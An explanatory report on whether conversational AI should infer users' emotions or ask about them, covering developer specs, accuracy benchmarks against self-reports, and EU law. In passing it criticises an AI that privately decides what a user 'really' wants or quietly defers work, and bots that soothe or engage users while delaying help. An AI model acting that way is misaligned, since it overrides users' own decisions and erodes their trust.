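# Should AI systems infer users' emotional states or ask about them directly?

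## What it means to infer or to ask, and who favours which

A conversational AI system can infer a person's feelings and wishes from evidence such as wording, tone of voice or facial movement, or it can ask about them. Researchers have worked on inference since the 1990s, under the name affective computing, and for about as long on software that checks with its user before acting. Chatbots have made the choice between the two common, because customer-service bots, tutors, coding assistants and companion apps all have to respond when a message sounds upset. Psychologists, regulators, designers and AI companies disagree about how these systems should respond, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

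### Terms and signals

*Affect* is what a person feels at a given time. It includes emotions, which are short and usually about something (anger at a broken script), and moods, which last longer and often have no clear object (an irritable evening). Psychologists commonly place affect on two scales, *valence* (unpleasant to pleasant) and *activation* (calm to excited). Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in activation, so a system that reports only these two numbers cannot distinguish them.

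*Intent* is what the user wants from the exchange, which they may have stated only in part. A *preference*, such as a liking for short answers, lasts across many conversations. Someone who asks for a short answer at midnight has shown an intent, but they may not like short answers in general. A system that remembers its users can easily get this wrong.

A user's intent is also distinct from their emotional state. A system may correctly judge that a customer is angry without knowing whether the customer wants a refund, an explanation or an end to the conversation. It may also know what someone wants without any estimate of how they feel, and for many tasks that is enough.

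*Inference* means estimating affect or intent from signals the person gave for some other purpose, such as the wording of a complaint. *Elicitation* means finding out by asking. Elicitation yields a *self-report*, the person's own statement of what they feel or want, whereas inference yields an *observer label*, a judgement by someone else or by a model. Either can differ from what the person actually feels. People misread their own states, and they sometimes have good reason to hide them, as an employee might when the employer's software asks about stress. But even an inaccurate self-report has the advantage that the person knows they made it and can take it back.

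AI systems can infer emotional states from word choice, punctuation, capital letters and emoji in text, or from pitch, loudness, speed and pauses in speech. Cameras record facial movements, and wearable sensors measure heart rate or skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats. Systems can also use behaviour, including typing rhythm, repeated clicks, abandoned tasks and the time of day.

These signals do not all measure the same thing. Skin conductance tracks activation but gives little clue to valence, so delight and dread can produce the same rise. Most signals also have causes unrelated to feeling. Markus Brinsa, who writes the commentary site Chatbots Behaving Badly, points out that a raised voice may mean anger, urgency, a bad connection or poor hearing. Text can mislead too. In another of Brinsa's examples, software scores a calm customer as satisfied even though they have already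 decided to cancel, and flags another who seems furious but is only in a hurry. The kind of signal also matters legally, because the EU's rules on emotion recognition depend on the use of biometric data such as faces and voices.

### Four ways to answer one message

Suppose a programmer writes to an AI assistant at 1 a.m.: "third time this has failed. just fix it". "This" is a script that moves customer records into a new database.

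The clipped, lower-case text and the behaviour around it, including three failures and a late hour, suggest that the user is frustrated and tired, though some people always write like this and some work nights. The user's intent is also less clear than it looks. "Just fix it" could mean that the script must run tonight even if it skips the records that cause the error, that the user is sick of patches and wants the underlying fault repaired, or simply that the user doesn't want an explanation. Knowing for certain that the user is frustrated would not show which of these the user meant.

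The assistant could silently guess that the user is tired and annoyed, fix the script without explaining the problem, and reply, "Fixed, it runs now." If the guess is right, the user gets what they wanted with no effort. If it is wrong and the user needed to know why the script kept failing, the answer is worse, and the user can't correct the guess because they can't see it.

The system could state its guess and invite correction: "Three failures in a row sounds frustrating. Shall I get it running now and leave the cause for tomorrow?" This is a *tentative reflection*, which starts as inference and ends as self-report if the user answers. It could also leave out feelings and guess only at intent, which is probably more useful for this user: "I take it you want this running tonight, even if the cause has to wait. Is that right?" Either version gives the user one more message to read and answer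 at 1 a.m. If the guess about frustration is wrong, a calm user also has to deal with a mistaken comment about their mood.

The system could ask an open question. "How are you feeling?" would be a strange reply to this message, and a user who wrote "just" might take it badly. An open question about intent, such as "What would count as fixed for you tonight?", is more defensible. This is a *clarifying question*, one asked before acting to settle what the user means. It does not steer the user towards the system's own guess, but it takes the most effort to answer, and the user has already given an instruction.

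The assistant could also respond to the request without regard to emotion. It would read the error log, look for what the three failures have in common, fix it and report the change, as it would if the user had made the same request politely at noon. This is a strong option for this message because the user mostly needs a working script, and no tone of voice will make up for a fourth failure. The approach works worst when the feeling is itself the problem. If the user had written "I can't do this any more", a competent reply about databases might miss something serious.

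A designer can combine these approaches in a single reply. For example, the assistant might shorten its answer based on an unstated guess about the user's emotional state, but still ask before deleting records.

### What a language model picks up anyway

A language model's replies will tend to vary with the user's tone even if its developer chose to ignore emotion and built no emotion detector. The model computes each word of its reply from all the text before it, including the missing capitals, "third time" and "just". In the writing from which models learn, clipped complaints tend to draw apologies and brisk answers, so the model's reply will tend to differ from its reply to "Hi! Could you look at this script when you have a moment?" A developer can train the model to reply more evenly, but the model will still receive the tone along with the request unless another program first rewrites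 the message in neutral words.

Cameras and sensors are different in this respect. Somebody has to decide to switch them on, and a designer who doubts the value of face reading can leave them off. With text, the decision to collect the signal has already gone by, and the practical choice concerns what happens next:

- whether the system writes down a label, such as "frustrated, 80 per cent";
- whether anything changes because of it, such as the length of the reply or a transfer to a human;
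- whether the reply mentions it;
- whether it goes into storage, where "gets frustrated easily" might colour a conversation next month.

A designer who accepts one of these need not accept the others. Shortening one reply and keeping no record is a small matter compared with putting a note on a named customer's file that every support agent can see for a year, even if both are based on the same eight words. For a mood score computed from text, Chatbots Behaving Badly proposes asking what changes because of the score. Brinsa does not object to a score that prompts a human to look more closely. But if the person is treated differently and never learns why, the company has in effect built a secret file.

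### Who favours which

The case for inferring goes back to Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, whose book *Affective Computing* (1997) gave the field its name and much of its research agenda. Picard argued that computers would serve people better if they could recognise and respond to emotion. She gave the example of a piano tutor that could tell an interested pupil from a frustrated one and adjust the lesson. Human teachers do this constantly, mostly without asking. Asking also interrupts the activity, since a pupil who has to rate their frustration every two minutes must keep stopping to do so, and may grow frustrated with the rating itself. Some people, such as small children and people in a panic, cannot easily answer. Affective computing does not rule out asking, however. Picard and two colleagues later built a program that asked frustrated computer-game players about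 their feelings through on-screen text and buttons, without using sensors.

Chatbot developers have since argued for inferring distress on safety grounds, because people in distress do not always say so. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, that was meant to help ChatGPT recognise signs of distress more reliably. OpenAI reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. That figure measures the quality of the replies, not the accuracy of the recognition, since a model can misjudge someone's state and still reply well.

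Doubts about inference centre on whether outward signals reliably show what a person feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists who have reviewed the research on faces argue that people scowl for many reasons and often do not scowl when angry. European lawmakers took up such doubts in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Recital 44 cites serious concerns about the scientific basis for inferring emotions, and lists limited reliability and lack of specificity among the shortcomings. Chatbots Behaving Badly overstates this by saying that the regulator wrote "no scientific basis" into law.

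Designers who prefer asking start from a concern for user control. In the 1990s the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that software should leave decisions visibly in users' hands rather than guess what they want. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research sought a middle way in the 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, where "mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. His test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting, and then acted, asked or did nothing depending on that estimate and how bad a mistake would be. Those who favour asking more strongly add that people have some authority over descriptions of their own minds, and that a system that asks respects this even when it could have guessed correctly.

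The camps often have different systems in mind. Brinsa complains that the label "emotional AI" covers software that reads faces, scores the mood of a text, changes its behaviour when someone is distressed, performs sympathy, or tries to keep people emotionally engaged. One can reject face reading and still want a bank's chatbot to slow down for a customer who is panicking about fraud. Brinsa takes roughly this position and calls such adaptation good design when done well, but is wary of unearned trust, since a support bot that soothes an upset customer for twenty minutes may only be delaying help.

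In the 1 a.m. message, the user reports an event, "Third time this has failed", which the assistant can understand without a theory of how people express emotion. Even a sceptic about emotion recognition can accept an assistant taking the three failures into account. The dispute begins when the system infers from them that the user is frustrated, and then that the user will not want an explanation.

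### What the developers have published

Two large developers have written down how they want their models to handle that move. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec. A year before the current version, OpenAI (2025) treated the problem mainly as a risk of error, such as an assistant deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wanted the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

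The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec gives more weight to understanding. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The guidance now rests on five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and adds limiting harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and care. Care is the value closest to the subject of feelings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes a limit on care, which is that the model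 should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the central passage on how far a model may go in inferring what someone has not said. OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience because it fails in cases the user did not foresee. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgement for the person's. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. By the same reasoning, the assistant at 1 a.m. might mention that a rushed change to customer records is risky, but it should not quietly put the work off until morning because it has concluded that the user is too tired.

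A new subsection, "Consider context carefully", deals with evidence from earlier conversations, stored memories and files. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, sets out its main rules:

- The model should keep what the user said apart from what it concluded for itself.
- It should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- A preference that it has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.
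- Where the matter is unclear or sensitive, or the action costly, it should disclose its assumption or ask.

OpenAI's example of asking is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed. In this report's terms, the Spec allows silent guesses in ordinary cases and calls for a stated guess or a question as the stakes rise. Mowshowitz has a similar reading, in which the model should incorporate context silently or naturally where it can, and check when it expects that the person might not endorse the request on reflection.

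Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026. Anthropic calls it the final authority on how its Claude models should behave and says it was written primarily for Claude. The constitution asks Claude to consider the goals behind a request and to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too freely. For the failing script, too literal a reading would hide the error message without fixing the fault, and too free a reading would redesign the whole database. Anthropic notes that waiting for a human reply during long tasks can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask its question while it keeps working, and should pause especially before a destructive step. Claude should also care about people's long-term interests while respecting their right to run their own lives. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide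 it but should also help that person find support elsewhere.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as an attempt to form character. OpenAI also removed passages on kindness and loving humanity from the new Spec because it considered them "style guidance", and Mowshowitz thinks removing them was a mistake. On inferring and asking, the two companies take similar positions. Both want the model to look past the user's literal words, and to check with the user when a mistake would be serious.

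Both texts describe intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes, as Constantin reports, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases, a complaint that matters more to anyone hoping to design from the Spec. The case of the altered bank details has an overdetermined answer, since almost anyone would ask. The message at 1 a.m. is harder, because both a wrong guess and a question would have a downside for the user.

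## Testing whether an inferred emotion matches what the person reports

Whether an assistant can safely act on a guess that its user is frustrated depends on how often such guesses are right, which published accuracy figures for emotion recognition seldom show. Researchers usually collect posts, recordings or film clips and pay strangers to say which emotion each one shows, without checking with the person who wrote the post. They train a model on some of these observer labels and test it on the rest, so a score of 80 per cent means that the model agreed with the strangers 80 per cent of the time.

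The choice of test material can make models look even more accurate than they are. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, point out that popular datasets of emotional conversation come from scripted television and material for language learners, and that most contain no self-reports. An actor playing an angry customer tries to make the anger visible, which can make it easier to detect than the anger of a real customer, who may not be trying to show it.

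Observers' labels are a sensible standard for some tasks, such as judging whether other readers will find a comment abusive, but a poor one for a system that tells people how they feel. In a few studies, researchers have therefore asked the writers and speakers themselves what they felt.

### Scoring agreement between a guess and a report

Percentage agreement is misleading when an emotion is rare. Suppose a woman marks 10 of her 100 posts as angry. A reader also marks 10 as angry, but only 4 of them are posts she marked. The two agree on those 4 and on the 84 posts that neither marked, so their agreement is 88 per cent. A reader who never marked anything as angry would agree with her 90 per cent of the time.

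*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both people marked a tenth of the posts at random, they would agree on about 82 per cent of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). With actual agreement of 88 per cent, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the reader who never sees anger.

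*F1* leaves out the easy cases that neither person marked. It combines *precision*, the share of the reader's "angry" labels that the author agrees with, and *recall*, the share of the author's angry posts that the reader finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives a result closer to the lower of the two. In the example, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.4. When a test has many emotions, *macro* F1 averages the scores for each emotion, so grief counts as much as joy. *Micro* F1 pools all the labels, so common emotions affect the score most.

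For ratings on a scale, such as valence from 1 to 7, researchers use the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC). An ordinary correlation is high whenever two sets of ratings rise and fall together, even if one is always too high. The CCC also drops when the system's guesses are too high, too low or too spread out. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and a system follows them perfectly but always guesses two points too high, the correlation is 1 and the CCC is 0.33.

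### Written messages

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 US social media users, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year. The users labelled each of their posts with every emotion it expressed, choosing from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the user's age group, gender and race (the in-group), and three differed on at least two of these (the out-group). Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

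Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions. The macro F1 was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for the in-group and 0.28 for the out-group. The models scored higher because of their recall, which was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for the in-group and 0.24 for the out-group. They named more emotions and so caught more of the right ones, but their labels were no more likely to be correct than the in-group's, with a precision of 0.38 for both.

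A precision of 0.38 means that 38 of every 100 emotions the software names are ones the user would have reported. If an assistant with that precision remarked on its user's mood in ten conversations a week, about six of the remarks would be wrong. A recall of 0.50 means that it would also miss half of the emotions the user would have reported.

A macro-averaged score is only a rough guide to how often a system will be right in use, because it gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones. A system that mostly remarks on gratitude would do better than its score suggests, while one that looks for rare states will raise more false alarms. Many errors are also minor. Telling someone they sound joyful when they would have said excited does little harm, but mistaking annoyance for sadness can make the whole reply unsuitable.

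The posts that everyone read correctly tended to state the emotion, using words such as "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. The misread posts included one introducing a pet dove, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. The 1 a.m. message about the failing script falls between the easy and hard cases, because it has a strong cue in "third time this has failed" but no word for a feeling.

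Li and colleagues asked people which emotions their *posts* expressed, which probably made the task easier because someone rereading an old post is partly in a stranger's position. The gap would probably have been wider if people had reported what they felt while typing. More than half of the posts also included pictures, which most messages to an assistant do not.

### Newer models

The models in that test date from 2023 and 2024. Two tests published in May 2026 used later models, and their results support different conclusions.

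*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 short accounts of emotionally significant events from people in Britain and the United States, who labelled their own feelings. Five strangers read each of 500 of these accounts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the writers' labels clearly better than the human readers did for negative emotions, and about as well for positive ones. The models often missed hope and gratitude.

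In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven American adults held 200 live chats with AI models on assigned topics such as debt, siblings and breakups. The participants could tag any turn with words from a standard list of twenty, including "upset", "jittery" and "proud". Eleven models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the chats turn by turn and predicted the tags. None scored above 0.141. Three people who tried the same task on seven of the chats did slightly better.

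| Test | Material | Models' F1 | Human readers' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Social media posts, 28 categories | 0.40 | 0.32 in-group, 0.28 out-group |
| Sun and colleagues, negative emotions | Written accounts of events | 0.61–0.62 (two strongest models) | 0.54 |
| Sun and colleagues, positive emotions | Written accounts of events | 0.52–0.54 (two strongest models) | 0.53 |
| Lubrano and colleagues | Live chat, 20 tags | 0.11–0.14 | 0.17–0.19 (seven conversations) |

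The rows use different lists and different kinds of F1, so scores can be fairly compared only within a row. Some of the drop in the last row comes from the scoring, which counts "nervous" as wrong when the user chose "jittery". But giving partial credit for words close in valence and activation raised the models' scores only to between 0.23 and 0.28.

The text the models read matters at least as much. The event accounts were written with a chatbot that asked people guided questions and assembled their answers, so the models were reading the product of a careful interview. People leave out most of that detail in ordinary chat. The chat scores also hardly depended on model size. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, scored 0.136 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.140. Models released since then may do better, but this suggests that much of the shortfall comes from information that was never in the text.

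An experiment by Sun and colleagues supports that reading. They gave the models the writers' own explanations of how they saw the event, such as whether they had felt in control of it. Every model then rated the event more as the writers had, and most identified the emotions somewhat better, as measured by micro and macro F1. When the models wrote such explanations themselves, the extra reasoning did not make up for information that only the writers had, and the results mostly got worse. GPT-5.2's score on negative emotions, averaged across accounts, fell by 0.10. The models tended to write in exaggerated emotional language and then rely on what they had written.

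Lubrano and colleagues also tested whether models could tell what the users wanted, with better results. After each conversation, the users picked their main aims from a short list that included venting, sorting out feelings and thinking through options. The best model's picks overlapped with theirs by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were worse at predicting which of several replies a user would prefer. The best, Opus 4.7, got 65 per cent of comparisons right, against 50 per cent expected by chance, and five of the eleven models' rankings tended slightly towards the reverse of the users' order on average.

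Success at naming a user's emotions was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with success at predicting the preferred reply. This is some of the best evidence that recognizing affect and recognizing intent are separate problems. It gives developers little reason to expect that a better emotion detector will produce better replies.

In a customer service study, Labat and colleagues had 179 people write to what they believed was a chatbot, while a human operator typed the answers. Afterwards, the participants labelled the emotions in their first conversation. Their labels differed notably from those of outside readers, with the best agreement on neutral messages, gratitude and anger. A support bot that reacts only to plain anger will therefore probably match customers' own reports more often than one that tries to separate annoyance from disappointment, although these participants were acting out scenarios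 and had no money at stake.

### Voices

Developers of voice systems often present tone of voice as a more direct sign of feeling than words. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested this in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on podcast recordings labeled by observers, then tested them on MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own activation and valence right after talking.

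Activation is supposed to be the aspect of emotion that the voice shows best. The audio model's activation predictions had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.48 with observers' ratings of the monologues, but only 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings. Language models given the transcripts did little better at matching the speakers' activation ratings. Most of the models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' reports of valence.

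Better engineering may not help much, because the human observers had the same trouble. Their ratings agreed with the speakers' own at about 0.30 for valence and slightly below zero for activation. A model that copied the observers perfectly would still fail to identify which speakers felt agitated. A call-centre display that rates a caller's "agitation" from tone of voice may be a fair guide to how the caller sounds, but on this evidence it is almost no guide to how agitated the caller feels.

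The most encouraging result is that agreement on valence was higher in passages that mattered more to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate each passage's personal significance from 1 to 5. In the most significant passages, the CCC for valence rose to about 0.8 in the monologues and 0.7 in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. In the least significant ones, it was near zero in the monologues and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

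The high figures are less reliable than they look, for several reasons. The model that rated significance, gpt-oss-20B, also produced the best predictions, so it may have selected the passages that were easiest for it to interpret. The researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand. The significance ratings may also have just measured emotional strength. The researchers took the near-zero correlation between significance and valence as evidence against this, but a linear correlation would also be near zero if the significant passages were both the very happy and the very unhappy ones. In that case, the CCC would rise simply because widely spread ratings are easier to match.

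With that caution, the result suggests when guessing is safer. A system has a fair chance of telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones when people talk about something important in their own lives, but very little chance with small talk, hypothetical cases or other people's news. However, the passages where guessing works best are often those where the person has more or less said how they feel and where a mistake would hurt most. Briefly checking with the person in those cases is a small burden compared with the harm it can prevent.

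### Faces, groups and cultures

Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists have raised doubts about reading emotions from faces, based largely on a review that Barrett and four colleagues published in 2019. In it, they estimated that people scowl, on average, less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. Much of the older evidence that faces are readable came from studies in which viewers matched posed photographs of actors to a short list of emotion words.

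Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and two other psychologists replied in the same journal that the problem was testing only six basic emotions. In their view, people express dozens of emotions through face, body and voice together, so such a test will miss most of the pattern. In 2021 Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries, and found that sixteen kinds of facial expression turned up in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are related to situations, but the researchers had no reports from the people filmed, and an expression that is common in a situation does not show what a particular person feels. The link is weaker where researchers have compared faces with self-reports. A 2021 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the strength of a reported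 emotion and that of the expected expression.

Culture affects how people read faces too. In a 2014 study, Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues asked members of the Himba, a herding people in Namibia, to sort photographs of posed faces into piles by feeling. The piles did not match the supposedly universal categories. A system trained on one population's labels may therefore apply that population's way of reading faces where it does not fit. Nearly all the tests against self-reports described here used English speakers, mostly Americans, so nobody knows how much worse the scores would be elsewhere.

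Within one country the differences are smaller. Li and colleagues found that strangers who shared an author's age group, gender and race identified the emotions in the author's posts more accurately than those who did not, by 0.04 in macro F1. This difference was reliable but much smaller than the gap between any reader and the author. Giving the language models the author's demographic details barely improved their labels, and the median F1 stayed at 0.4. Developers would therefore gain little accuracy by collecting users' race or age for this purpose.

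Mental health made a larger difference. In the chat test by Lubrano and colleagues, the models' partial-credit score was 0.31 for participants without a diagnosis and 0.20 for those with a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or autism. All eleven models scored lower for the diagnosed group. Only five participants had a diagnosis, and the researchers suspect that the list of emotion words suited them less well. If the finding holds up, guesses will be least reliable for some of the people developers of distress detection most want to help.

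### How well people do

People are worse at inferring emotions than they think, which weakens the argument for emotion inference that people do it every day without asking. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's perspective helps people understand them. Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, spot lies and fake smiles, and predict a partner's tastes. Of 336 people who read about eight of these tasks, two-thirds expected that imagining the other's perspective would help. It did not consistently improve accuracy on any kind of task, and overall it slightly reduced it.

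The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One partner in each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Those who used their own methods got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life got 3.95. That drop could be due to chance, but their predictions were also significantly further from their partner's actual answers on average. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6 exactly right.

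People predictably do better after hearing the answers, and the questions were about opinions, not emotions. But people who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half, so asking gave them specific facts and no general insight into their partner. Confidence was also no guide to accuracy. Participants thought they had about 14 answers right when they had about 6, and those who had asked were hardly more confident than those who had imagined. Designers often tell language models to put themselves in the user's place, as Sun and colleagues did, but the human results give no reason to expect much from that instruction.

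Therapists set a higher standard for comparison because they have training and weeks of contact with each client. Hannan and colleagues (2005), in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure*, found that clinicians rarely predicted correctly which clients would not benefit from therapy. A questionnaire, combined with rules about how fast a client should be improving, identified all the clients who ended up worse, 85 per cent of them by the third session.

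The contrast is a little unfair to the therapists. The summary of the results gives no count of false alarms, and a rule that flagged every client would also catch all those who got worse. The researchers also used the clients' questionnaire answers to decide who had got worse, so the method was predicting later scores on the same questionnaire. Lambert (2015), whose group developed the questionnaire, describes this "lab test" as a self-report measure that takes about five minutes. This matters for the choice between inferring and asking because the successful method asked clients how they were, then used a formula to infer from their answers who would get worse.

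*Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined whether therapists noticed when their clients got worse. Clients at a university counselling centre filled in the same questionnaire before each session. The researchers read therapists' notes from 70 sessions at which a client's score had clearly worsened since the start of treatment. Only 15 of the notes (21 per cent) recorded that the client was worse. Among 41 cases where the score had worsened sharply since the previous session, 13 notes recorded the decline. Some therapists may have noticed and not written it down, but the researchers doubt that this explains most of the gap.

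Given these results, matching human readers is a weak standard for software. Models often meet it, but a person who would not want a stranger's guess about their emotions on file has no more reason to want a model's guess there.

### When the self-report is wrong

All of these tests treat the person's own account as the truth, but that account can be unreliable. People explain their own mental processes poorly and are less candid about sensitive subjects. Some say "fine" out of politeness or because they do not want to discuss their feelings with a machine. Being asked about a feeling can also change it.

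Self-reports are unstable as well. In the pilot by Lubrano and colleagues, one of the human readers happened to receive one of his own conversations from some weeks earlier. His new yes-or-no answers about the replies he would have preferred matched his old ones 80 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for other people's conversations. His rating of how well the AI had met his needs also changed. This is only one man and one conversation, but it suggests that no reader, human or machine, could get a perfect score on such a test.

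The timing of the self-report matters too. The speakers in MuSE rated themselves straight after talking and hardly agreed with observers. The actors in IEMOCAP rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreed with observers at 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay probably explains much of the difference. If so, the actors were partly reporting how they looked. A system that asks "How did you feel earlier?" may get the same kind of answer.

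None of this means that observers are right when they disagree with the person. Noise in the self-reports lowers every score, and some of the 62 mismatches in 100 will be errors by the people reporting. We can't tell how many, because no instrument measures feelings directly. We can only compare how useful each kind of evidence is for other purposes. Eyal and colleagues cite reviews in which people's reports of their conscious beliefs and feelings predicted their behaviour better than other measures did. The therapy research offers a more practical test. In studies that Hatfield and colleagues describe, clients who had been doing badly had better outcomes when a programme alerted therapists that the clients' answers had worsened. The answers gave therapists useful information that they had often missed.

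Outside signals are better evidence than self-report when the important fact is not a feeling. If a driver sincerely says she is alert but her eyes keep closing, the car should go by her eyes. Similarly, a failing script's error log is a better guide to what went wrong than its owner's account. Outside signals can also help when someone cannot answer or has a strong reason not to, although a person who hides a feeling may be entitled to keep it hidden.

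The evidence is also weakest for people who conceal their emotions. These studies treat self-reports as the truth, so they mark a model wrong when it correctly infers that someone who says "I'm fine" is not. They therefore can't show how often models do this. Researchers would need to check the inferences against later evidence, such as a customer who says he is satisfied but cancels the next day, or a patient who admits a month later that she had been hiding how bad things were.

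## Checking which inferences the law forbids, permits or requires

Designers must check whether an inference about a user's feelings is lawful, even if they think it is accurate enough to use. Most of the rules depend on the signal used, the setting, and what happens to the person afterwards. The EU has the most detailed rules, which forbid many inferences or attach obligations to them. China, New York and California instead require makers of companion chatbots to detect certain states in users and respond to them.

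The EU's AI Act puts duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and market them under their own name, and on *deployers*, who use the systems professionally. It also covers providers outside the EU if they sell there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Much of the practical detail comes from non-binding guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

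### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as AI systems "for the purpose of identifying ..." of people on the basis of their biometric data. The Act's rules on emotion recognition all depend on this definition, and the biometric data requirement largely determines which systems it covers.

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, list voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat, brain activity and the way a person types among the sources. This definition is broader than the one in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which counts data as biometric only if they allow someone to be identified.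 A vendor therefore cannot avoid the AI Act's rules on biometric data by showing that its software is unable to tell callers apart.

The content of written text is not biometric data, and the Commission places all inference of feelings without biometric data outside the ban. It gives the example of a system that analyses the tone of an article. An assistant that infers from the words "third time this has failed" that the programmer at 1 a.m. is frustrated is not doing emotion recognition in the legal sense, but it would be if it inferred this from how fast and unevenly the programmer was typing. Rapid clicking on an unresponsive button is harder to classify. A plain count of clicks resembles an error log, but their rhythm and force come close to what the Commission calls behavioural biometrics.

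This line reflects how intrusive an inference is better than how reliable it is. The lawmakers' doubts about accuracy also apply to guesses from text, so establishing that such a guess is lawful doesn't show that it is correct.

The Commission reads "emotions" broadly, so a company cannot avoid the definition by saying that its system detects an "angry attitude". Pain and fatigue fall outside the definition because they are physical states, so a car may monitor its driver for drowsiness. Merely observing an expression is also outside it. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile, but software that infers from the smiles that they are happy is recognising emotion. Likewise, a voice system may detect that someone is shouting, but it is recognising emotion if it infers that they are angry.

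Because the definition includes the word "intentions", it also covers software that concludes from a caller's tone of voice that they are about to cancel a contract, even if the software never names a feeling. It does not cover software that reads "I want to cancel" in a typed message.

### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article does not mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it in line with the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data, so inferring emotions from text is not prohibited under this reading. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. According to *Chapter II*, an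 independent guide to the prohibitions, consent does not make a prohibited practice lawful, so employers cannot avoid the ban by getting staff to agree.

Lawmakers chose these two settings because workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. The European Commission therefore interprets "workplace" broadly, to cover contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants, as well as shop floors and video calls. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its cashiers look happy. A company may not analyse voices and faces to monitor the emotional tone of hybrid meetings, even to prevent conflict. The Commission does allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results are not shared with the human resources department and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

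In education, whether a product is legal can depend on whether a school requires it. An adult may use a language-learning app that infers emotions at home, but a school may not make its pupils use it. Exam software may track a student's gaze to catch cheating, but it may not also measure anxiety. Inferring pupils' interest and attention from biometric data is also forbidden, which rules out much of what early affective computing researchers hoped tutoring software would do in schools. Tutoring software may still offer an easier exercise after four wrong answers in a row.

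The Commission wants both exceptions read narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, but not general stress monitoring. A system that detects burnout or depression among staff is therefore still prohibited, even if the employer wants to help them. The safety exception applies to protecting life and health, not to preventing theft or fraud. An employer might measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but could not use the readings to judge that person's performance.

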